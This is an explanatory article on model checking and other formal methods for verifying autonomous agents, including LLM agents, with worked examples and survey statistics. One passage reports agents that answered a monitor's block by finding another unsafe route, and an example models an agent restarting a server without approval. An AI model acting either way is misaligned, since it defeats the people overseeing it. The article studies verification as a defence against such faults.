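# Model checking for the verification of autonomous software agents

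## What a software agent is and what model checking does

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, writes the requirement as a logical formula, and gives both to a program called a model checker, which searches every state the system can reach. If the requirement fails, the search usually finds a run that violates it, which the engineer can read step by step. Designers of circuits and communication protocols were the first to use the method. Since the 1990s, researchers have also applied it to software agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions towards goals without step-by-step instruction.

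### Two kinds of agent

People have argued for decades over how to define "agent". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, found no definition that the field accepted and settled for four properties. An agent works without direct human intervention, exchanges messages with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Even fairly simple programs nearly qualify. One of their examples is the "softbot", which exists entirely inside a computer. It acts by issuing commands, such as one to move a file, and observes by issuing others, such as one to list a directory.

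Much of the verification literature deals with a narrower type, the BDI agent, which a programmer writes in terms of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The words sound psychological but have a technical meaning here. For Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, beliefs are the information an agent holds about itself and its surroundings (some of it possibly wrong), desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give a small example, an agent with the goal of getting home and three plans for doing so:

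- If a train is imminent, walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it and walk home.
- If it is not raining and there is a bicycle, cycle home.
- In any circumstances, walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one and walk home.

When the goal arises, the agent collects the plans written for that goal, drops those whose conditions are false at that moment, picks one of the rest and carries out its steps. If a step fails, the agent abandons that plan and tries another. The goal fails only when no applicable plan remains.

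An LLM agent need not have such a list. A large language model picks each action, and the programmer supplies plain-language instructions and a set of tools, which are functions the model can call. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its instructions and the user's task, then responds with one or more tool calls, each naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software executes the calls and returns the results, and the model either calls more tools or writes a final reply. A customer-service agent might look up a booking, compare it with the airline's refund policy and issue the refund, though nobody wrote down that sequence in advance.

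Anyone can read the three plans above and list what the agent might do next. This is much harder with a neural network. Fisher and colleagues, writing well before LLM agents existed, preferred agents with explicit reasons because, although systems run by neural networks can also act autonomously, the reasons for their actions are often opaque.

### Why testing goes only so far

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves correctly. The first difficulty with testing an agent is that it can behave in so many ways. Winikoff and Cranefield counted these ways for BDI agents. Their smallest example has 62 actions under three layers of goals. Each goal has two plans, and each plan above the bottom layer has two subgoals.

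Suppose at first that nothing ever fails. The number of ways to achieve a goal is the sum of the ways to carry out each of its plans. The number of ways to carry out a plan is the product of the ways to achieve each of its subgoals. A goal in the bottom layer has 2 successful runs, a goal in the middle layer has 2 × 2² = 8, and the top goal has 2 × 8² = 128, which is few enough to test them all.

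The counts rise when plans can fail and the agent falls back on the alternative. If a plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, a goal with two such plans can succeed at the first attempt in 2*s* ways and at the second in another 2*fs* ways. The counts for the three layers become 4, 1,024 and 6,332,669,231,104. Recovery from failure is a major reason to build an agent this way, and it accounts for nearly all of the growth. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and programs that reach that maximum are very unusual.

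Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that such a tidy tree of goals is artificial, so they also analysed a business-process agent with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful runs without failure handling and between 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on the number of steps assumed in each plan.

Testers usually do not try to cover every path. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard, that the tests together should exercise every branch of the program at least once, and found that 141 tests suffice for the same 62-action agent. That number is feasible, and not much higher than for an ordinary program of that size, which needs up to 122 tests if it has a realistic share of error-handling code. But testers generally regard branch coverage as a bare minimum, and it suits agents poorly because what a plan does can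 depend on what happened before it. For example, an agent might catch the bus from the office, or it might try the train first, fail, and catch the bus from the station half an hour later. Tests that achieve branch coverage can exercise the bus plan without ever trying the second case.

An agent's surroundings are also hard to predict. A rescue robot's sensors may miss a survivor under rubble, and no designer can list everything that an earthquake leaves behind. Software environments change too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators migrate databases, change data formats and update the tools that an agent calls. An agent that passed a test before such a change may fail it afterwards.

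An agent is harder to test when it works with other agents. Fisher and colleagues describe a team of two robots, one that finds survivors and another that lifts the rubble off them. Whether a survivor gets out depends on both programs and the messages between them, so testing each robot alone can't show whether the rescue will work. The number of cases also grows with the possible timings. If each robot carries out ten steps in a fixed order, and the two sequences can interleave in any way, there are 184,756 possible orderings.

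LLM agents add another difficulty, because repeating a test does not reliably repeat the result. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it, but agents that could solve a task still often did not solve it in all five runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) found similar inconsistency in five agent configurations tested on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs.

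Not all of this variation is harmful. In Yagubyan's experiments on six somewhat older models, repeated runs mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1), but the arguments varied more (0.69). Variation in the arguments had no clear link with failure, but variation in the sequence of tools did. The half of the cases with more consistent sequences reached the right result 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the other half. Still, a single passed test of an LLM agent is rather weak evidence about the next run, because it is only one sample from a distribution.

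Testers usually can't try every input, so they have long sorted inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, then tested one member of each class and the cases at the edges. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that agentic systems weaken the assumptions behind these techniques, because the classes of input, the range of actions and even the boundary of the system may change before anyone can enumerate them. Even for conventional software, testing can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none.

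### Formal verification and its three main forms

Formal verification aims to show that faults are absent by proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. Testing checks only the runs that somebody tried, while a successful formal verification covers every run that the mathematical description allows, including those that nobody thought of. The result is only as good as the description and the requirement. Three techniques appear throughout the literature on agents.

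Theorem proving searches for a proof that a requirement follows from a description of the system written as logical statements. People usually guide the search. It can handle systems with infinitely many states, but when no proof is found, the engineer may not know whether the requirement is false or the proof is hard to find.

Model checking tests whether a model satisfies a formula. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the formula. Nobody has to construct a proof. However, the model must be finite and small enough to search, and the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables or agents.

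Runtime verification needs no model of the whole system. A monitor checks the events of the current run against the requirement and reports a verdict on the run so far. It can therefore be used on a system whose internal workings nobody understands. It cannot show that future runs will meet the requirement, and for some requirements it detects a violation only after the harm has occurred.

### Does model M satisfy formula f?

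The models are usually Kripke structures. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) define such a structure M as a finite set S of states, a relation R that lists the pairs of states between which the system can step, and a labelling L that gives the basic facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so that no run stops. One state, s₀, may serve as the start.

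The going-home agent makes a small illustration. Suppose that it is raining, that a train is imminent and that the agent tries the train first. Five states are enough:

| State | Fact true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | at work | s₁ |
| s₁ | at the station | s₂ (train cancelled), s₃ (train runs) |
| s₂ | at the bus stop | s₃ (bus runs), s₄ (no buses) |
| s₃ | home | s₃ |
| s₄ | stranded | s₄ |

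A path is an infinite sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which R allows each step. This structure has exactly three paths from s₀. One goes home by train, one goes home by bus after the train fails, and one reaches s₄ and stays there forever.

Requirements about paths need a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. Two such operators are G, "always from now on", and F, "now or at some later point". A safety property states that something bad never happens, written G ¬bad, where ¬ means "not". It holds on a path if no state xᵢ on the path has the label "bad". A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, written F good. It holds on a path if at least one xᵢ has the label "good". For this agent, G ¬stranded is a safety property and F home is a liveness property.

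Model checking determines whether formula f is true in structure M at state s₀, written M, s₀ ⊨ f. For a formula about single paths, such as the two above, this means f holds on every path starting from s₀. Computation tree logic (CTL), covered in a later section, includes "on all paths" or "on some path" in the formula itself.

The model violates both properties, and the path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₄, s₄, and so on is a counterexample to each. The path violates the safety property as soon as it reaches s₄, so its first four states are enough to show the violation. No finite prefix can refute the liveness property, because the path could still reach home later. The loop at s₄ refutes it by repeating forever, and a model checker can report this infinite path in finite form, as a few steps followed by a cycle.

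If we delete the step from s₂ to s₄, and so assume that the buses always run, both formulas are true. The agent's plans haven't changed, only the description of its surroundings. A "yes" from a model checker always depends on the assumptions in the model, and with agents the assumptions about the surroundings are often the doubtful ones.

### Where the method came from

From the 1960s, formally verifying a program meant writing a proof by hand, usually for a program that takes an input, computes and stops. Clarke and colleagues recall this work as an intellectual success that did not scale, because a short program could need a long proof. It was also poorly suited to programs meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems and communication protocols. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for these programs, using the operators F and G. With "next" and "until" added, his logic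 is now called linear temporal logic (LTL).

In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, in the United States, introduced CTL and an algorithm that decides whether a finite structure satisfies a CTL formula. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, in France, independently developed essentially the same method with a slightly weaker logic. Logicians at the time wanted to know whether a formula could be true in *some* structure, and many of them found it odd or uninteresting to ask whether it was true in one given structure. Emerson remembers somebody calling the idea "disorienting". Among the reasons he gives for its later success are that the check is automatic and that it finds bugs, which is useful when most programs are wrong. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the Association for Computing Machinery's 2007 Turing Award. The University of Texas at Austin's *Computer Sciences Professor Wins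 Highest Honor in the Field* (2008) describes the award as widely considered the highest honour in computing.

Model checking was extended to agents through logic. Research on agents grew rapidly in the late 1980s, and in 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a logic for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. It added operators for these three attitudes to a branching-time logic of the same family as CTL. Two years later they showed that, for simplified versions of this logic, the time needed to check a given agent model against a requirement grows only linearly or polynomially. This made model checking look practical for agents, provided a model of the agent was available.

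## How often model checking is used, and why it is chosen

Reviews of research on verifying agents often describe model checking as the most widely used approach. Four reviews have counted papers by technique, so this claim can be checked for different kinds of agent. *Agent systems verification* (Abu Bakar and Selamat, 2018) covers agent systems in general from 1995 to January 2017, before LLM agents. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) covers robots from 2007 to 2018, and *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) covers them from 2007 to 2024. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for studies of LLM agents published between 2022 and May 2026.

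| Review | Studies | Model checking | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Bakar and Selamat | 231 | 96, including other formal and model-based methods | Testing and debugging during development 36, runtime verification 20 |
| Luckcuck and colleagues | 63 | 32 | Software frameworks 10, combined methods 8, theorem proving 3, runtime monitoring 3 |
| Azaiez and colleagues | 181 | 130 | Combined methods 31, runtime verification 24, theorem proving 18, plan synthesis 17, control synthesis 15, specification only 6 |
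| Dantas and colleagues | 38 | 4 | Runtime monitoring 6, static analysis 3, theorem proving 2 |

The claim is right about research on robots and probably right about research on older software agents. It doesn't fit the classification of LLM-agent studies, where runtime monitoring is slightly more common than model checking, although both counts are very small.

### What the reviewers counted

Abu Bakar and Selamat searched for papers that combined "agent system" or "multi-agent system" with a word for the activity, such as "verification", "testing" or "monitoring", and a word for its result, such as "correctness" or "faults". They found 358 papers, kept 193 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, and reached 231 by following citations. They give the share of the largest class, which has 96 papers, as 44%. That implies a total of 218 papers, but 96 out of 231 is 42%.

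That discrepancy matters less than the fact that the class combines model checking with "formal method" and "model-based verification", so we can't tell from the total how many of the 96 papers used a model checker. Even if only two in five did, that would be 38 papers, still more than the 36 on testing and debugging during development. Another formal method in the class could be more common than model checking, but most of the design-stage tools that Abu Bakar and Selamat describe are model checkers. Theirs is the only one of the four reviews that covers software agents from before language models, so the answer is less certain for those agents than for robots.

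The robot reviews count model checking separately. In May 2018, Luckcuck and colleagues ran three Google Scholar queries, for formal modelling, formal specification and formal verification of robotic systems. They read the first five pages of results, examined 156 papers and kept 63. They excluded purely software-based systems, so a BDI program that flies a pilotless aircraft is eligible but Wooldridge and Jennings's file-moving softbot is not.

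Azaiez and colleagues searched much more widely, getting 20,764 results from the ACM and IEEE libraries and Google Scholar. Filtering by title, abstract and keywords cut these to a few hundred, and closer reading left 181. They too required the system to be a physical machine, one that can move around in its environment.

Many papers use more than one technique. Azaiez and colleagues counted 210 uses of the six single techniques in 181 papers, so some of the 72% of papers that used model checking also used another technique. Similarly, several of the papers that Luckcuck and colleagues list under model checking also appear under software frameworks, most of which contain their own model checker.

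Azaiez and colleagues found 31 papers that applied formal methods to robots' machine-learning components. These papers used a mix of techniques similar to the mix in the other papers. The main exception was control synthesis, which generates a controller from the requirements and was more common in the machine-learning papers.

Model checking is less common in research on LLM agents. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues collected, six are background works, such as general surveys and basic agent designs. The other 32 deal with stating requirements, verifying agents or enforcing rules on them, and only four of these fall under model checking.

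The class boundaries are loose. One of the six "runtime monitoring" studies checks a robot's plan before the robot starts, and two of the three "static analysis" studies use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Reclassifying those three studies by method would give five studies of runtime monitoring, four of model checking and four of theorem proving. No technique has a clear lead in a field this small.

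Yet Dantas and colleagues also call model checking the most common "algorithmic backbone" of the approaches they survey. Both statements can be true because a tool can use a model-checking algorithm without being classed as model checking. AgentProof, which they class as static analysis, extracts a graph of an agent's workflow, turns a safety policy into a small automaton, and searches the combinations of the two for a violation. This is a variant of a standard model-checking algorithm. ProbGuard, a monitor, uses recorded runs to learn a graph with a probability on each transition, then uses it to estimate the risk of reaching an unsafe state.

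A count by algorithm narrowly supports the remark. Dantas and colleagues classify 15 studies as verification. Four are benchmarks, and two use a language model to judge plans. Of the other nine, five search the states of a model and four rely on theorem provers. Including ProbGuard, which they classify as enforcement, would raise the number that search a model's states to six.

### Whether the searches favoured model checking

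Azaiez and colleagues searched for "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving" by name, and they warn that this may have inflated their paper counts for all three. They conclude that the counts cannot show how common these techniques are relative to methods the search did not name.

This bias doesn't explain why model checking is so far ahead of the other two, because the search terms included all three. The earlier robot survey searched for none of them by name and found a larger gap, with 32 papers for model checking and 3 for each of the others. Abu Bakar and Selamat also left model checking out of their search terms, but they included testing, debugging and monitoring, which should have favoured its competitors.

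Distortion from the choice of databases is harder to rule out. Azaiez and colleagues left out Springer and Scopus because they did not support the necessary searches or exports. Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal-methods conferences, and the review could find those papers only through Google Scholar, where the export tool stopped at 999 results. It isn't obvious which technique this undercounts most.

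The two robot reviews are also not independent, because they cover some of the same years and share two authors, Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck. A few groups produce a good deal of this research. At least six of the 32 model-checking papers in the 2019 survey share an author with the survey, including the article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster on the rescue robots. These researchers are prominent in the field, so the overlap is not improper. But a paper count partly measures how much such groups publish, and a group that has built a model checker will keep using it.

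For LLM agents, missing studies are a bigger problem than biased search terms. Dantas and colleagues used eight search strings, of which two named model checking, one named runtime verification, one named particular tools, including a runtime monitor, and none named theorem proving. When they repeated the searches in September 2026 to check their screening, they found only 13 of their original 38 studies, along with ten eligible studies that already existed at the time of the first search but that it had missed. Ten more studies could easily reverse the order of classes that have six and four members.

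Model checking's share may also be changing. Azaiez and colleagues observed that in the robot literature, the use of runtime verification rose substantially from 2013, and the use of theorem proving rose more recently. They suggest that researchers may be turning to theorem provers to complement model checking where there are too many states.

### Why researchers choose it

Luckcuck and colleagues think model checking is chosen mainly because it is automatic, which makes it relatively easy to use, and because the idea of checking every state resembles exhaustive testing, which makes it easy to explain to people without training in formal methods. They believe theorem proving is rarer because its tools are harder to master. They suggest runtime monitoring is used less because developers often see it as a separate, later step that does little for the design.

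These reasons are largely guesses, as the survey acknowledges. The reviewers classified papers and did not ask researchers why they had picked a technique. In *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a short account of the same work, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) again write that ease of explanation "may be" the cause and that they "believe" provers are difficult to use. Each reason can still be compared with what is known about the methods.

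**Automation.** A model checker searches automatically, but engineers often have to prepare the model by hand. Luckcuck and colleagues note that the model must be crafted carefully for a particular model checker, which takes time and makes it hard to move the model to another tool. The search can also require a lot of memory. In one project on a domestic assistant robot, each safety property needed about 10 gigabytes.

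Model checking still requires training when tools automate part of the work. RoboTool, a program for designing robot software, automatically generates basic checks for a model checker, but editing them takes some skill in the underlying formal language, and many software engineers lack that skill. So model checking requires less expertise than theorem proving at the proof stage, but perhaps not much less for writing the model and the requirement.

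Emerson credited model checking's success partly to its ability to find bugs. A counterexample, which is a run that breaks the requirement, is more useful to an engineer than a failed proof attempt. None of the four reviews measured whether this difference leads people to choose model checking.

**Results that are easy to explain.** There is a little evidence on this. Dantas and colleagues describe a study with 12 users of VeriPlan, a planning tool for end users that includes a model checker. Model checking improved the quality of the users' plans and their satisfaction. The study was small and didn't compare model checking with another formal method. It suggests that non-experts can benefit from a model checker, but it doesn't show that a regulator or a customer would understand what a positive result depends on.

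The best-supported reason for choosing model checking is that it suits systems that make discrete decisions. A BDI agent picks from a finite list of plans at distinct moments, which is easy to represent as states and steps between them. Azaiez and colleagues found that 117 of the 181 papers they examined described the system this way, and 88% of those used model checking.

Verifying continuous movement calls for tools other than model checking. Two of the three theorem-proving papers in the 2019 survey concern physical motion, one of a ground rover and the other of a surgical robot. Both used provers designed for systems that mix step-by-step decisions with continuous change. The rover's designers proved that it would not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. Researchers who model-check a moving robot commonly divide its surroundings into a grid first, so the result applies to the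 grid.

But the association between state-based models and model checking does not show whether researchers choose the model or the checker first. A researcher who intends to use a model checker has to describe the system as states and transitions. Luckcuck and colleagues' explanations are partly circular. They attribute the popularity of temporal logic and state-based models to that of model checkers, and elsewhere attribute the popularity of model checking partly to the number of papers that use temporal logic.

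Researchers also choose model checking because suitable tools for agents have existed for years. By 2017, MCMAS could check statements about what agents know, and AJPF could check BDI programs directly. Other model checkers handle exact timing or probabilities, which is useful for robots with deadlines and unreliable sensors. Newcomers can therefore start with a tool that already supports the field's concepts. Again, the influence runs both ways, because popular methods attract people who build tools.

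A shortage of expertise may have held theorem proving back, although the surveys don't measure this. If it is the main obstacle, theorem proving should gain ground on model checking as language models take over writing proofs. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, which uses a language model to write proofs for Dafny programs, reached 86% correct proofs on a benchmark, 16 percentage points above the previous best. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the Dafny verifier checks each proof. Someone must still make sure that the requirement is the right one, as with model checking.

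The best-supported explanations for choosing model checking therefore seem to be that it suits discrete decisions and that tools for it are available. Automation is also an advantage, but one that is easy to overstate. The idea that people choose model checking because outsiders find it easy to understand is still mostly a guess.

### Use outside research

Published papers are a poor guide to how often companies use model checking, because researchers can publish models of robots that nobody builds and companies can verify products without publishing anything. Dantas and colleagues state that their review excludes the internal safety systems of AI companies. None of the four reviews counted deployed agents, so their figures for published work can't be read as rates of industrial use.

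The reviewers' comments on practice suggest that formal methods of any kind are unusual. Luckcuck and colleagues describe resistance among robot developers, who see formal methods as a complicated extra step that lengthens development without adding value to the product. A lack of suitable tools makes this resistance worse. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a 2016 article on robot swarms for these opinions and note that another publication had recorded similar ones 19 years earlier. They also report that industry has used formal methods successfully in some notable cases, and Azaiez and colleagues add that some standards recommend or even require them.

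The 32 model-checking papers also can't be counted as 32 verified robots, because a published verification may not cover the program that runs. Luckcuck and colleagues found few papers that generated runnable code from a formal specification, and in those it was often unclear how the code related to the original model. They complain that researchers seldom share models, code and realistic case studies that haven't been tuned to one formalism.

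Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the only method for LLM agents with demonstrated production use, but that use need not involve formal verification. They report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, which combines a detector of malicious prompts, an audit of the agent's written reasoning and a scan of the code the agent generates. They group it with heuristic approaches, which offer no formal guarantee. They also describe two recent multi-agent systems, one for disaster response and one for monitoring wildfires, whose developers relied on a fixed order of execution, strict output formats and empirical trials. Neither team stated a safety requirement formally or checked a model.

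Two systems are too few to generalize from, but they are consistent with the rest of the evidence. Most agents in use have probably been tested and given some engineering safeguards, but not formally verified. Model checking is the most common choice among the small group of researchers who have already decided to use a formal method.

### Choosing a method

Luckcuck and colleagues point out that engineers lack clear guidance on which formal method suits which system. A method's popularity is a weak substitute for that guidance, because different methods establish different things. The customer-service agent that handles airline refunds, for example, might have to look up the refund policy before issuing any refund.

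To use model checking, an engineer could model the software around the language model and allow the language model to call any available tool at any step, since nobody can predict its choice. If the refund tool is always available, the model checker returns a short counterexample in which the agent looks up the booking and refunds it at once. The engineer might then lock the refund tool until the agent has looked up the policy. With the lock in the model, no sequence of choices breaks the requirement. This result holds however the language model behaves, provided the real software has the same lock. It doesn't show whether the agent understood the policy it looked up.

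Theorem proving could verify the lock for any number of customers and bookings, whereas a finite model has to limit both. A proof takes more work, but it makes sense for a small piece of code on which a lot depends.

In runtime verification, the engineer puts a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor records whether the agent has looked up the policy in this conversation and blocks any refund attempted before the lookup. But blocking a bad step doesn't complete the task, and Dantas and colleagues describe agents that responded to a block by finding another unsafe route.

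A tester would instead run the agent through, say, 100 simulated conversations. Suppose none contains an early refund. If the true rate of early refunds is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.03, so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3%. With 10,000 such conversations a day, that could mean 300 early refunds daily. The bound also assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones. But testing can reveal whether the agent reads the policy correctly, refunds the right amount and treats the customer politely, which are hard to write as formulas.

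The methods can also be combined to make up for one another's limits. The going-home agent passes its check only if the buses are assumed always to run, and a monitor could raise an alarm if they stop. Luckcuck and colleagues describe research in which monitors detect that a robot's surroundings no longer match the assumptions of an earlier verification. Monitors can also be combined with provers, as when the rover's designers generated monitors automatically from the model they had proved safe. In the larger robot survey, Azaiez and colleagues found such combinations of formal methods in 17% of papers, up from 13% in the earlier survey.

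| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When it suits an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of the agent and its surroundings, a precise requirement, and enough memory and time for the search | Every run of the model meets the requirement, or there is a run that breaks it. The result carries over to the real agent only as far as the model is accurate | The agent chooses among a limited number of plans or tools, and the order of events matters. It is also useful early, before the code exists |
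| Theorem proving | A logical description of the system, a precise requirement, and a person or program able to find the proof | The requirement follows from the description in every case, even with infinitely many states. A failed attempt usually settles nothing | The agent moves continuously or handles unlimited data, or a small component is critical enough to justify the effort |
| Runtime verification | A precise requirement and access to the events of the running agent | The monitor detects violations visible in those events, and can prevent some if it sees actions before they take effect. It gives no assurance about future runs | The agent's inner workings are opaque, as with a language model, or its surroundings may depart from the assumptions of an earlier check |
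| Testing | An agent that runs, realistic situations, and a way to judge the outcome | A failed test proves that a fault exists. Passed tests give at most a statistical estimate, valid for similar situations | Nearly always, and especially for the whole system and for qualities that nobody can state as a formula |

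## Turning an agent into a model with finitely many states

A model checker can search only a finite graph, but an agent handles text, numbers and clock times, and interacts with people and machines whose behaviour nobody can describe completely. An engineer therefore has to decide which of these details to keep in the model.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server. When the server stops responding, the agent asks a member of staff for permission to restart it and waits for an answer. Once it has permission, it restarts the server and goes back to watching. To keep the agent from waiting indefinitely, its programmer added a timeout, after which it restarts the server anyway. The timeout lets the agent restart the server without approval, a fault included deliberately in this example.

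### Building the model step by step

The engineer first separates the part of the agent that makes decisions from the parts that sense and act. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) does this for satellites that fly in formation. A conventional control system operates the thrusters and reads numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. A layer of software turns the numbers into facts, such as "thruster x is broken", and the agent reasons only about the facts. This discards little information that the agent needs because, as *Verifying autonomous systems* points out, its choices usually depend on whether a value has crossed a threshold, yes or no, rather than on the exact value.

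The model of the restart agent includes the rules for asking, waiting and restarting, but leaves out the code that polls the server and the script that reboots it.

An engineer could instead keep the decisions and the physics together in a hybrid automaton, a model in which each state has its own equations for quantities that change continuously. Dennis and colleagues decided against this because hybrid automata scale poorly as the decisions become more complicated, and because one part of such a model is hard to check without the rest.

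Next, the engineer chooses the facts to include in the model. It needs every fact that the requirement mentions or that affects what the agent does later. Five are enough here: *idle*, *waiting*, *approved* (the agent has recorded an approval), *restart* (it is restarting the server) and *done*. Without *approved*, a permitted restart and a forbidden one would have the same label, and the engineer could not directly specify which one is wrong.

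The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the property being checked, even if it matters a great deal to the agent's users. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes a model of the messages passed between a robot's software components. This model omits what the messages say and what the robot is doing, but keeps the rate at which each component sends messages and the size of each receiver's buffer, which is enough to check that no buffer ever overflows.

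The engineer then lists each of the agent's actions with its conditions and effects. The restart agent can ask for permission when it is idle. It can begin a restart when it has approval or when the timeout has expired. After the restart, it marks the job as done and returns to watching.

The agent's environment needs a similar list. While the agent waits, the member of staff may approve the request or stay silent, and the timer may run out. The model has a separate transition for each of these possibilities but assigns them no probabilities, and the model checker follows them all.

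Finally, the engineer writes down the transitions. The agent starts in s₀.

| State | Facts true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | idle | s₁ (the server stops responding and the agent asks for permission) |
| s₁ | waiting | s₁ (no answer yet), s₂ (approval arrives), s₅ (the timeout expires) |
| s₂ | approved | s₃ (the agent begins the restart) |
| s₃ | approved, restart | s₄ (the restart finishes) |
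| s₄ | done | s₀ (the agent goes back to watching) |
| s₅ | restart | s₄ (the restart finishes) |

Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but only these six combinations can occur. The agent restarts the server in s₃ and in s₅, and it has approval only in s₃.

### What the restart model leaves out

The model has no clock. A transition might take a second or a week, so the model shows the order of events but not whether the agent acts quickly enough. It also allows a run that stays in s₁ forever, which a working timer would prevent.

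In the model, the member of staff can't refuse. The closest they can come is not replying, and the timeout may follow. Every restart succeeds, and there is only one server, so the agent can't mistake permission to restart one machine for permission to restart another.

These omissions are reasonable if the engineer only wants to know whether the agent can begin a restart without approval. But the model also assumes that an approval always answers the current request. Suppose the staff member is slow, the timeout expires and the agent restarts the server. An hour later the server fails again and the agent sends a second request. If the approval of the first request arrives now, the real agent may take it as the answer to the second. The model represents this as an ordinary step from s₁ to s₂, so checking the model cannot reveal the mistake. To find it, the engineer would have to number the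 requests and record which one each approval answers.

Engineers have no mechanical test for whether a model has enough detail. Luckcuck compares the skill of judging this to that of designing good tests or simulations, and cites an encouraging result by Sotiropoulos and colleagues. They studied 33 bugs from a robot's field test and could reproduce all but one in a simulation with little physical detail. The study covered only one robot and used simulation rather than model checking, but it suggests that many faults in autonomous systems don't depend on fine detail in the surroundings.

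### Why the surroundings are often unrestricted

The restart model assumes that an approval can arrive only while the agent is waiting. This assumption about the staff and the messaging system may be wrong. Many researchers avoid such assumptions by letting any percept, or piece of information from outside the agent, arrive or fail to arrive at any time.

Dennis and colleagues first read the satellite's program to find out which percepts its sensor layer could produce. There were four kinds, which indicated that the satellite was close to a position, that a thruster was broken, which fuel line a thruster was using, or that a route to a position was ready. They then replaced the outside world with a small program that picks a random set of percepts each time the satellite acts. During a check, the model checker branches at each random choice and explores every possible set.

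One reason for doing this is that nobody has an accurate model of the real world. A detailed model would contain many assumptions. Dennis and colleagues argue that these are hard to find in the model's code, and even the modellers may not notice them all.

Another reason is logical. Let R be the set of runs that can happen in reality, and M the set of runs that the model allows. If the surroundings in the model are permissive enough, and the rest of the model is accurate, M contains every run in R, so a requirement that holds on every run in M also holds on every run in R.

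The converse is false, because the model checker can report a counterexample that is a run in M but not in R. This is a false alarm, though Dennis and colleagues call it a "false negative" because a requirement that holds has failed its check. For example, the model violates the requirement that every request eventually leads to a restart, because it can wait in s₁ forever, but an agent with a working timer satisfies it.

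False alarms are common when a requirement says that something good must eventually happen, because unrestricted surroundings can always prevent it, for instance by never giving the satellite a route. A requirement that something is possible on *some* path can instead pass when it should fail, because the model may contain a path to success that depends on a percept that never occurs in the real world.

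An engineer can remove false alarms by restricting the surroundings again, but this hides assumptions in the model. Dennis and colleagues preferred to write the assumptions into the requirement, where anyone reading the result can see them. For a requirement φ and an assumption ψ, they checked the formula ψ ⇒ φ, "if ψ then φ". In one check, ψ was the assumption that a request for a route always produces one and that following the route always brings the satellite to the right position. Under these two conditions, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position.

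Their search robot, which looks for a trapped person on a three-by-three grid, shows how this can expose an assumption that is easy to miss. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly. They also had to assume that the person stays still, because otherwise the robot and the person could keep missing each other forever.

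Leaving the agent's surroundings unrestricted makes the search much larger. When the satellite's thrusters could not fail, only two percepts might or might not arrive, and the check covered 33 states in 10 seconds. Allowing any of the three thrusters to fail raised the number of percepts to eight, which can combine in up to 2⁸ = 256 ways after each action. This check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour and 19 minutes, even though it tested a weaker requirement that allowed the satellite to miss its position if it believed a thruster was broken.

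Dennis and colleagues also wanted to show that the satellite reaches its position despite a broken thruster, provided that repairs work. The assumptions needed for all three thrusters made the problem too large to build in a reasonable time, so they allowed only thruster x to fail. This reduced the check to 2,890 states and about 7 minutes. It also restricted the surroundings again, and they published the list of permitted percepts with the result so that readers could see the restriction.

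Even surroundings without such cuts were somewhat restricted. Percepts could change only when the satellite acted, because the model treats reasoning as instantaneous. A satellite could receive only messages that the other satellites' programs could send, so the checks do not cover corrupted messages or hostile senders. That may be acceptable for a closed formation of satellites, but it would be a serious gap for an agent that reads email from strangers.

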